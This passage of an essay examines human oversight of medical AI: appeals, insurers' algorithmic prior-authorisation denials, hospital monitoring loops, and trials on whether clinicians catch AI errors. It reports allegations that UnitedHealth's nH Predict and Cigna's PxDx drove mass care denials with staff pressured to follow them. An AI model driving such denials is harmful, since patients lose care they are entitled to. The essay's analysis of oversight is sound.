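| Its performance | How accurate it is, how anyone knows, what the diagnosis mainly rests on, what the alternatives are, and what would lead to a new decision | The grade rests on the width of the canal at one level, and a radiologist will look again if walking gets harder |
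| The division of labour | What the AI did, what health professionals did, and who is responsible | No radiologist read the scan, and the surgeon answers for the recommendation |

Few patients will want all this information, and Ploug and Holm don't think every patient should get it. Hospitals must always tell patients that they used advice from an AI system, but that is the only mandatory disclosure. Developers and hospitals must have the rest ready, and staff must know how to explain it. None of the thirteen items requires anyone to trace the software's calculations step by step, so the list doesn't rule out accurate software whose workings nobody can follow. Ploug and Holm would hold doctors to a similar standard, since doctors can also be biased and can't fully reconstruct their own reasoning, though questions about training data don't apply to them.

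The list is practical, and a careful hospital should have most of the information in it anyway. Its weakness is that it begins with a patient who already wants to contest something.

### When there seems to be nothing to appeal

In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 people scanned have a severe narrowing. The software finds 95 of them, misses five, and wrongly reports a severe narrowing in ten others. Those ten will meet a surgeon, and they will have good reason to ask questions if the surgeon recommends an operation. The five who were missed will get a normal report, which will relieve some of them, and they will have no refusal to appeal.

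A human who reviews cases only on request will therefore hear about the false alarms and almost never about the misses. This also turns the second of Cohen and colleagues' six reasons into a reason against relying on appeals. If the developers learn from successful appeals, and nearly all of those come from people with false alarms, they will be tempted to raise the software's threshold for reporting a narrowing. The software would then miss more patients, and complaints would fall.

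How bad this is depends on what patients can notice for themselves. Someone whom DERM has taken off the urgent skin cancer pathway can see if the mole grows. Someone whose spinal stenosis was missed on a scan knows that their legs still hurt, and a doctor who doubts the normal report can appeal for them. A person with an unsuspected tumour on the same scan may notice nothing until much later.

It would help here to include one item from Ploug and Holm's list, a statement of what would lead to a new decision. In a normal report, the hospital could tell the patient to ask for a radiologist's reading if walking is no easier in six weeks. The hospital has to volunteer this, because a patient whose diagnosis was missed won't think to ask. It could also arrange the second reading automatically for anyone who comes back with the same symptoms.

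### Insurance denials in the United States

Appeals are more likely to work in insurance because patients usually know when the insurer has refused them. Many American patients need prior authorisation, meaning that the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people, 99 percent of members need it for some services.

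The health policy organisation KFF reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Only 11.5 percent of the denials led to an appeal, but 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. That makes roughly 380,000 reversals and 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed.

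The four-in-five overturn rate is not a reliable estimate of the error rate for all denials. People with strong cases are probably likelier to appeal, and KFF notes that some requests may have failed at first only because documents were missing. The figures also cover all denials, whether or not an algorithm was involved. But there were so many unchallenged denials that if even one in five was wrong, the appeals process left about 725,000 mistakes in place, nearly twice as many as it corrected.

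Appeals don't always have a high success rate. In traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorisation for far fewer services, only 28.7 percent of first-level appeals succeeded in 2022. Among the private insurers, the success rate in 2024 ranged from 51 percent at Kaiser to 95.5 percent at Centene.

The best-known dispute about algorithms in these decisions concerns UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. Potter (2026), writing as a critic of the industry, describes the case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. A program called nH Predict compared him with a database of about six million patients to estimate how many days of care he should need. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further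 care, until he died.

The lawsuit alleges that patients who appealed these denials won about 90 percent of the time, but that only about 0.2 percent appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the 9,980 denials that nobody appealed would stand. Potter explains that the "90 percent error rate" in many headlines comes from the success rate of appeals, so it describes only the few denials that people challenged.

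Employees could in theory depart from the estimate, but they had a strong reason not to. Internal documents showed that naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the program, set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, according to Potter, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

A separate lawsuit against Cigna concerns physicians' sign-offs. The plaintiffs say that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. That would be about four times as fast as the radiologist with four seconds per report.

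These are mostly allegations. In the UnitedHealth case, the judge held that federal law displaced several state-law claims but let the claims for breach of the insurance contract go ahead, according to Midpage's case summary, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). The plaintiffs then sought the company's records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) granted their requests, wholly or partly, in six of seven categories, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

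Bar-Ilan University's *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop* outlines remedies that state lawmakers have proposed. Some bills would restrict the use of AI in prior authorisation or claims processing. Others would require a human to review denials, insurers to disclose their use of AI, or a professional to take responsibility for deciding what is medically necessary. The article's author asks whether a physician under such a rule would supervise the AI or merely lend it legitimacy.

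If the Cigna allegations are true, a doctor already signed off on each denial, so a law that required only a doctor's review might change nothing. The law would need to specify what the doctor must look at and give someone a way to check that they did. It could require insurers to record how long each review takes and how often reviewers reject the software's answer.

Federal rules have moved a little in this direction. Since January 2026, insurers have had to give specific reasons for denying prior authorisation, and they must publish their denial, appeal and reversal rates every year, according to California Insider. The reasons help patients decide whether to appeal. The published rates are more useful to regulators and researchers, who can spot an insurer that loses 95 percent of its appeals even if most of its members never appeal.

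### Making the institution justify the system

A broader proposal is based on looking at rates instead of individual cases. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require or recommend a human check on algorithms used by governments, and found two faults. Most research suggests that people can't do this checking, and the promise of a check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad algorithm and blame the employee who operates it.

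Green also thinks the policies have contradictory aims. Agencies adopt algorithms for consistency, then add humans for flexibility. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use risk scores as long as the scores didn't change their decisions. As Green says, a score that can't change any decision is pointless. A hospital makes the same mistake if it buys software to improve its radiologists' readings and then tells them to decide as they would have without it.

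Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must write a report justifying the use of an algorithm before anyone uses it. Green considers some uses unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the algorithm's role depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in open and rigorous tests. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would leave it mostly or entirely to the algorithm, and warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, only humans should decide. In mixed cases, humans should decide without the algorithm unless research shows that it helps them.

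If the agency wants a human to oversee the algorithm, it must also show that the oversight works. Green suggests testing the arrangement on lay people first, then on the professionals who will use it, and continuing to monitor it afterwards. The agency then reports to the public or an elected body, which can refuse permission. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council discusses and approves it.

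Green's approach divides the spinal pathway much as Muyskens and colleagues did. Measuring the canal takes little discretion, so software may do it if it performs well enough in tests, while recommending an operation takes a lot. But Green puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use the software, and on anyone who offers a human reviewer as the safeguard. A department that wanted to rely on its radiologist to catch errors would first have to show that the radiologist catches them.

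Green also argues that even excellent review of individual cases can protect a system that shouldn't exist, because critics find it harder to object to a system with quality control. The target that naviHealth allegedly set illustrates this. A conscientious reviewer might protect some patients from a wrong prediction, but reviewing individual files wouldn't address whether the company should discipline staff for departing from the prediction.

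The proposal fits some parts of medicine better than others. Green was writing about courts, police forces and welfare agencies, and a private insurer has no city council to approve its plans. But KFF reports that in January 2026 the US government began testing AI and similar technology for prior authorisation in traditional Medicare in six states, for services that include the treatment of orthopaedic pain. This is close to what Green had in mind, because a public body is using an algorithm to help decide about patients' care.

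### Loops around the software

An approval before use won't help if the software gets worse afterwards. Herrmann and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Keeping the Organization in the Loop as a General Concept*, think that organisations have to stay in the loop as well as individuals. They first worked this out for factories that use AI to predict when machines will break down, and then compared it with radiology. They describe four loops, which would look roughly like this in a spinal clinic:

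- Using the AI: a clinician reads a grade and decides what to make of it.
- Customising the AI: someone adjusts or retrains the software when its grades turn out to be wrong.
- Doing the original task: clinicians diagnose and treat the patient, and find out in the process whether the grade was any use.
- Dealing with changes around it: the hospital buys a new scanner, or starts to receive a different mix of patients, and has to decide whether the software still suits them.

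The loops depend on each other. If a surgeon in the third loop finds a canal wider than the software reported, whoever is responsible for the second loop should hear about it. Herrmann and Pfeiffer's scheme in effect lists the channels a hospital would have to build for this feedback. When they turned to radiology, they found they had to add supervision, quality assurance and attention to the whole workflow.

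Writing such a path into the rules may not be enough. Thomas Herrmann observes in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) that managers' rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday habits. If surgeons think nobody reads the form for reporting doubtful grades, they will stop filling it in.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues, including Baum and Laux, describe one loop inside another. The inner loop is the task, which may or may not include a human. In the outer loop, overseers monitor the task, assess the risks, decide what to do, intervene, and then watch the effects. The outer loop resembles the one around the undersea robot, except that it usually needs several people.

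In their radiology example, software looks for bleeding on head scans. In the inner loop, the software highlights suspicious areas and gives a probability of bleeding, and a radiologist or emergency doctor decides on treatment. In the outer loop, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in how well the software performs over time.

Gaube and colleagues divide the outer loop into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects a report about one patient before it does harm. In systemic oversight, a developer tracks the software's performance over many scans and may retrain it. In compliance oversight, a hospital official enforces the law and the contract with the supplier, for example by using patients' reports to insist on retraining. One person can have a role in both loops. A radiologist who overrides a wrong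 result and reports that such results are becoming common helps the current patient and later ones.

The scheme makes it easy to see what a hospital has left out. If the hospital removes the radiologist and appoints nobody else, it has no real-time layer for the scan. It may have no systemic layer either, since the radiologist was the person most likely to notice a change. But more layers can mean that nobody feels responsible. When Gaube and colleagues tried their template on a hiring system, they found that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other.

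Professional bodies have begun to use similar pictures. *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, a diagram from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), shows separate clinical, design, governance and learning loops and includes a warning that a human "check" is not enough.

### An error that no single case reveals

The best argument for outer loops comes from an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that it was racially biased. The algorithm was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it measured need by the cost of their care. As Cohen and colleagues explain, Black patients in the data tended to cost less to treat, so the algorithm recommended less help for them than for equally sick white patients. Correcting the bias would have raised the percentage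 of Black patients receiving extra care from 17.7 to 46.5, according to figures quoted by Ploug and Holm.

A nurse who reviews the algorithm's decisions one at a time might see a Black patient with diabetes and high blood pressure whose score is just below the cut-off. The score matches the patient's modest past costs, and plenty of other people with diabetes score below the cut-off too, so the nurse has no reason to object. The problem becomes obvious only when someone takes several thousand patients with the same score and compares how sick the Black and white patients are.

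Ploug and Holm suggest looking for bias in an individual case by changing some of the patient's data and running the software again. This might not help either, because if the software works from costs, changing the patient's recorded race won't change the score.

Cohen and colleagues use this example to argue for hearing similar appeals together, as courts do in class actions, since a bias that is unclear in one case may become clear across many. This approach depends on patients appealing. A patient whom the algorithm passes over for extra care gets no letter of refusal and may not know that the programme exists, so she is in the same position as the patient with a missed stenosis. An audit avoids this problem because the auditors choose which cases to examine and can include people who never complained.

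A reviewer also can't fix the underlying problem. The nurse could add one patient to the programme, but only the people who run the algorithm can make it predict illness instead of cost. Even they might miss the problem unless someone asked whether cost was the right thing to predict, because the algorithm could have done perfectly on a test of how well it predicted costs.

### Too late for the patient

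One objection to supervising the system is that it does nothing for the people whose cases reveal the fault. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that longer-term oversight uses data from days or weeks to prevent *future* harm.

Suppose an update makes Spine AI miss a severe narrowing in 1 percent of scans. At Singapore's 67,000 scans a year, that is about 13 patients a week. A radiologist who reads a random 5 percent of the scans would find one of these misses every week or two, and the hospital might suspend the software after the third. By then, nearly five weeks would have passed, and the audit would have found three of the roughly 60 patients the software had missed.

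The hospital could then find most of the others by having radiologists reread every scan since the update. At the developers' estimate of 10 minutes per scan, rereading about 6,000 scans would take 1,000 hours and cost S$100,000. Most people with stenosis would still benefit from a correct diagnosis five weeks late. So the objection is weaker than it looks for slow diseases, provided that the hospital responds to an audit by rechecking past patients as well as fixing the software. Few of the proposals for supervision include much detail about rechecking past patients.

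It is much stronger where harm comes quickly or can't be undone. Patients whom the care algorithm passed over won't get back the years they went without extra help. Litigation is even slower. Lokken's family sued in November 2023, after his death. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) shows that in August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline.

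Supervision can start before the software is used on its first patient, as it does with Green's tests, and a hospital can limit in advance which patients' scans the software may read. These measures protect patients from faults that somebody has foreseen, and appeals can protect them from faults they notice in time. But a patient may still come in tonight with a headache and a small brain bleed that the software misses. She won't appeal, because her report is normal, and next week's audit will come too late to help her. Only someone who looks at her scan tonight and sees the bleed could help.

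## Do reviewing clinicians catch the machine's errors?

A radiologist reviewing a scan that the software has wrongly called normal might see the bleed, or might trust the software and miss it too. The radiologist will also review many scans that the software has read correctly, and will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. The rules mostly require that clinicians be able to overrule the software. Whether this makes patients safer depends on how well clinicians use that power.

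### The break-even point

Suppose a machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors, but wrongly overrules a share *f* of its correct results. Review removes c × e errors and adds f × (1 − e) new ones, so it helps only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

In a hypothetical example, software sorts spinal scans into "severe" and "not severe", and a radiologist catches 60 percent of its errors and overrules 2 percent of its correct results. The table shows the results for 1,000 scans, first with software that is wrong on 5 percent of them and then with software that is wrong on 1 percent.

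| | Software wrong in 5% of scans | Software wrong in 1% of scans |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 10 |
| Errors the radiologist corrects | 30 | 6 |
| Correct results the radiologist overrules | 19 | 20 |
| Errors after review | 39 | 24 |
| Value of *f* at which review breaks even | 3.2% | 0.6% |

The radiologist makes the weaker software safer but more than doubles the errors of the better software. To improve on the better software, the radiologist would have to overrule fewer than six of its 990 correct results.

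The calculation assumes that there are only two possible results, so that rejecting a wrong one always gives the right one. Spine AI has four grades, so a radiologist can replace one wrong grade with another. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad and ignores the cost of the radiologist's time. Finally, it assumes that *c* and *f* stay the same as the software improves, which is doubtful. A radiologist who almost never finds an error may stop looking carefully, and the few errors that good software makes may be on scans that anyone would misread.

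*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives general conditions under which a human and a machine together beat either one alone. It classifies each case by whether the human's own judgement, the machine's output and the final decision were right. If the human never rejects an answer that both of them reached, then for the pair to beat the machine, "corrective overriding", in which the human rightly rejects a wrong output, must be more common than "detrimental overriding", in which the human wrongly rejects a right one. This is the same condition as the inequality above.

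When Campagner and colleagues applied their method to seven clinical case studies, they also found what they call a "dominance trap", in which people intervened less to correct an algorithm that was much more accurate than they were. So *c* may fall when *e* does.

### When a miss is worse than a false alarm

Counting all errors equally is a poor guide if one kind does far more harm. In the earlier invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a severe narrowing, and the software misses five of them and raises ten false alarms. If the radiologist catches three of the five misses but wrongly reports a narrowing in 2 percent of the 890 patients the software correctly cleared, the review adds about 18 false alarms. Total errors rise, but the review is still worthwhile if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm.

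The opposite holds when the radiologist reviews the scans that the software reported as severe. The radiologist removes six of the ten false alarms but also wrongly dismisses 2 percent of the 95 true cases, which creates about two new misses. If a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, this part of the review does more harm than good. A hospital that considers a miss ten times as bad should therefore let this radiologist add findings freely but ask for a second opinion before removing one.

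Breast screening gives more realistic numbers. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* pooled studies of software that scores how suspicious mammograms (X-rays of the breast) look. At a high threshold, the software wrongly flagged about 10.8 percent of mammograms and missed cancer in about 0.12 percent. In 10,000 women, that is 12 missed cancers, and a reader who caught 60 percent of them would find about seven. If the same reader needlessly recalled 1 percent of the roughly 8,900 healthy women the software had cleared, 89 women would come back for more tests. Review would be worthwhile if a missed cancer is more than about 12 times as bad as a needless recall, and most women would probably say it is.

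### Experiments up to 2023

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in which people made decisions with a machine's advice. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before the recent trials of language models, and their participants included doctors, students and online workers. In more than 95 percent of the arrangements tested, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewing radiologist does.

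On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human alone or the AI alone. The combination beat the humans alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the humans were more accurate than the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

In one research team's bird identification task, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. When the same team had them detect fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

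The results varied widely between experiments, and few participants were reviewing work in their own profession with a patient's health at stake, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular hospital. The pattern is more useful because it fits the break-even calculation, in which a reviewer adds less as the machine improves.

Radiologists can also be misled in their own field. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion, and showed them suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82.3 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell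 from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that the AI in the experiment was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that nothing depended on the readings. These differences could bias the result either way. Radiologists may take less care in an experiment, but one who sees a wrong suggestion in nearly every third case also has more reason to be suspicious than one who sees a few a year.

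### Cancers that the software didn't mark

Reviewers may be especially bad at noticing what the machine has left out. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment by Yan Chen and colleagues, who tracked the eye movements of ten readers from Britain's screening service. The readers read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas.

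The tool missed cancer in 14 of the cases. On those cases, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent without the tool and 39 percent with it, and they looked at the images slightly less when using it. They coped better with false alarms, correctly clearing 39 percent of the 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, compared with 21 percent without it.

The study was small and by design included many more errors than a clinic would see. But if the pattern holds, it weakens the case for review as a safeguard. The reviewing radiologist is most needed for misses, because surgeons and appeals rarely catch them later, and the tool seems to make radiologists worse at finding them.

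A reader who finds 39 percent of the cancers that the tool missed is still better than no reader. The experiment is therefore a stronger argument against showing readers the tool's marks before they have looked for themselves than against having readers.

### Doctors using language models

A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis that a language model states in confident prose may take about as much thought as making one. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has helped clinicians more with finding things on images than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested this explanation.

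*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians, in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

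Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for their reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. Their top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 and 76.1 percent of cases, respectively. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the drop in those cases was probably larger than these averages suggest. Twenty hours of training didn't make these physicians reliable reviewers, though the trial can't show whether training helped, because it had no untrained group.

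Other trials test whether a doctor adds anything to a model that hasn't been altered to make errors. Sánchez describes one by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76 percent and those who couldn't scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, thought that a better way of working together might close this gap. They set up a version of GPT-4 to list where its diagnosis agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and to comment on each point. The 70 doctors scored 75 percent with ordinary resources, 82 percent with the model when the doctor went first, and 85 percent when the model went first. The model alone scored 87 percent in the detailed results, though the abstract gives 90 percent.

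The gap between model and doctor had almost closed, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the model helped the doctors, but neither trial found that the doctors improved on the model's performance, which the case for a reviewer requires. The same distinction applies to *First, do NOHARM* (2025), in which 101 American physicians handled written consultations better with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources.

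Emanuel and colleagues argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone will probably soon outperform physicians working alone and physicians who control an AI at five tasks, including diagnosis and choosing tests. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that they make an exception for radiology, where they say AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. Newer models have already replaced those in the *JAMA* paper's evidence, which if anything strengthens its prediction.

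The more serious weakness is that nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases and simulated patients, where somebody has already decided which facts matter and put them into words. A written case about the woman who stops walking because she is out of breath would include her breathlessness, and the model would probably notice it. In a clinic, a doctor might have to question her to find out. These trials therefore provide little evidence about the errors a clinician could catch by knowing something the machine was never told.

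Review seems to work better when the reviewer can improve part of an answer. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care for medical validity. An estimated 85.4 percent of physician-revised AI drafts scored 4 or more, compared with 64.6 percent of texts by physicians alone and 53.3 percent by AI alone. A physician editing a draft can fix one bad sentence and keep the rest, while a radiologist reviewing a yes-or-no result can only keep or reverse it. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results for creation tasks than for decisions, although the gain for creation tasks could have been due to chance.

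### Radiologists in daily practice

All the evidence so far comes from experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large American health system who read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. During the study, the health system introduced software that moved scans with suspected clots to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert.

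Radiologists agreed with the software in 97 percent of cases when it reported no clot and in 84 percent when it reported a clot. They rejected 30 percent of its positive results in the first year but 12 percent by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or stopped questioning it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because a record of agreement doesn't show whether the radiologist or the software was right.

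Follow-up scans help only a little in determining whether the radiologist or the software was right. Some patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software hadn't reported. In 54 percent of these new scans, neither the radiologist nor the software found a clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have cleared the clot. Only 3.8 percent of all patients scanned with the software had a second scan within 30 days.

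Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the software's positive results and others rejected almost none. If they saw similar patients, they can't all have been right, so some must have been dismissing real clots or accepting many false alarms. Yet the description "a radiologist reviews every scan" was equally true of them all. Deaths didn't change noticeably after the software arrived, so the differences had no obvious effect on the overall results, though a before-and-after comparison of death rates could easily miss a small effect.

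### What MASAI tested

The best trial of AI in screening reduced the number of human readers without removing them all. In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support, and excluded 19 of them.

In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial. About 90 percent of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader, which cut the number of readings by about 44 percent.

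*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screen. The table adds the raw counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

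| | AI support, one or two radiologists | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to check that interval cancers didn't increase by more than 20 percent with AI support, and the result met that standard. ecancer reports a 12 percent reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase, so the trial doesn't establish that AI support prevents interval cancers.

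Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the rest would probably have been found at a later screen, and finding them sooner may help. Others might never have harmed the woman. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses, so its results don't show how many of the 76 belong to each group.

Even so, using one radiologist with software instead of two radiologists for most women didn't make screening worse on any of these measures. A larger German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, also had favorable results, though it didn't assign women at random. It found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

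MASAI gives much less support to the proposal for the spine, which would go from one reader to none. Going from two readers to one still leaves somebody who can notice what the software missed. Jessie Gommers, the first author, says the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". The study also doesn't show how many of the software's errors the remaining radiologist caught, because no group's scans were read by software alone.

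Another result suggests that radiologist might catch cancers the program would miss. *Performance across different versions* applied two versions of a screening program to old mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1 percent. If the program had cleared every mammogram with a lower score by itself, the newer version would have missed about one in 15 of these cancers, and the older one about one in eight.

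Both versions also gave the top score to about 45 percent of interval cancers, which screening had not detected. Software and radiologists therefore miss partly different cancers, so each can correct some of the other's misses, as long as the radiologist doesn't simply adopt the software's score.

### Reading first

Hiding the machine's result until the reviewer has finished can protect the reviewer's independence. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had been suspicious. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading outperformed conventional reading. Triple reading takes advantage of the fact that radiologists and software miss different cancers, but it adds a reader to the two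 that screening programmes already struggle to find.

Diagnosing before seeing the machine's answer has worked less well with language models. In *From Tool to Teammate*, doctors who diagnosed first did no better overall than those who saw the model's answer from the start, and scored 8.9 percent lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. If the model is better than the doctor, a doctor who has already chosen an answer may hold on to it too long. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians corrected their wrong diagnoses after seeing AI advice in only 35 to 47 percent of cases.

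Everett and colleagues also noticed that the model's analysis might not be independent of the doctor's. When doctors pasted in their own answers with the case, the transcripts showed signs that those answers seemed to influence the model's output, although it was instructed to analyse the case first. If a doctor's mistake influences the model's answer and the two answers then match, the doctor may take the match as confirmation. To avoid this, a hospital has to withhold the doctor's answer from the model, and the model's answer from the doctor, until both are complete.

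### Showing the reviewer where to look

Another approach is to tell the reviewer how reliable each result is. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. In a more recent trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating and traffic light for each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

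The traffic light came from the averaged judgements of three models from other families, not from ChatGPT's own confidence. This may explain why it worked, since a model that makes a mistake may also be confident about it. But it also means that software did part of the checking, and the physicians' job was to act on a warning. The trial didn't test whether the three other models would do as well without the physician.

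### Sending only some cases to a human

MASAI's scoring is an example of routing, in which software decides which cases get more human attention. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes a proposal that goes further by clearly dividing the work. Depending on the setting, the AI would go first, the doctor would go first, or each would handle different cases. Pranav Rajpurkar, a proponent of the proposal, says radiologists are now "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it".

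Routing puts human time where it is most likely to matter, but it depends on the software identifying the difficult cases. If the software gives a cancer a low score, the case also gets less human review. In MASAI one radiologist still read the low-scoring scans, but if the software handled them alone, no radiologist would see them.

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, object that if software takes the routine cases, clinicians are left with only the hardest ones and may grow complacent or lose their skill. They offer no experiment to support this, and a radiologist who sees only suspicious scans might equally become more alert. Still, a hospital can't assume radiologists will be as accurate on a new mix of cases as they were on the old one.

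The software's threshold also needs checking at each new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services. The software found 54.1 percent of cancers over a long follow-up, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader, but raised slightly more false alarms. When the researchers installed it at 12 sites, they had to reset its threshold because the images differed too much from the earlier ones. A routing rule that is safe at one hospital could therefore send too few cases to a human at another.

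### Matching the reviewer to the errors

*Trust, Scrutiny, or Collaboration?* (2026) proposes matching the reviewer's task to the relative accuracy of human and machine and to how much their errors differ. To see why both matter, suppose a radiologist is wrong about 8 percent of scans and the software about 5 percent, again with only two possible results.

| Share of all scans | Their errors are unrelated | They mostly make the same errors |
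|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 0.4% | 4% |
| Only the software wrong | 4.6% | 1% |
| Only the radiologist wrong | 7.6% | 4% |
| Software right when they disagree | 62% | 80% |

If the radiologist and the software mostly make the same errors, resolving every disagreement correctly would remove only a fifth of the software's errors. Review could remove far more if their errors are unrelated, but the radiologist would still have to know when to accept the software's reading over their own. A radiologist who always kept their own reading would raise the error rate from 5 to 8 percent.

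A second radiologist could settle the disagreements, as in the "rule of disagreement" that Kempt and Nagel proposed. If this radiologist was also wrong 8 percent of the time, and all three sets of errors were unrelated, the final error rate would be about 1.4 percent. Only 12 percent of scans would need the second radiologist, though the first would have to read every scan independently. In practice the gain would be smaller because a blurred image can mislead all three readers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which groups of humans and AI models were more accurate than either alone because they made different errors.

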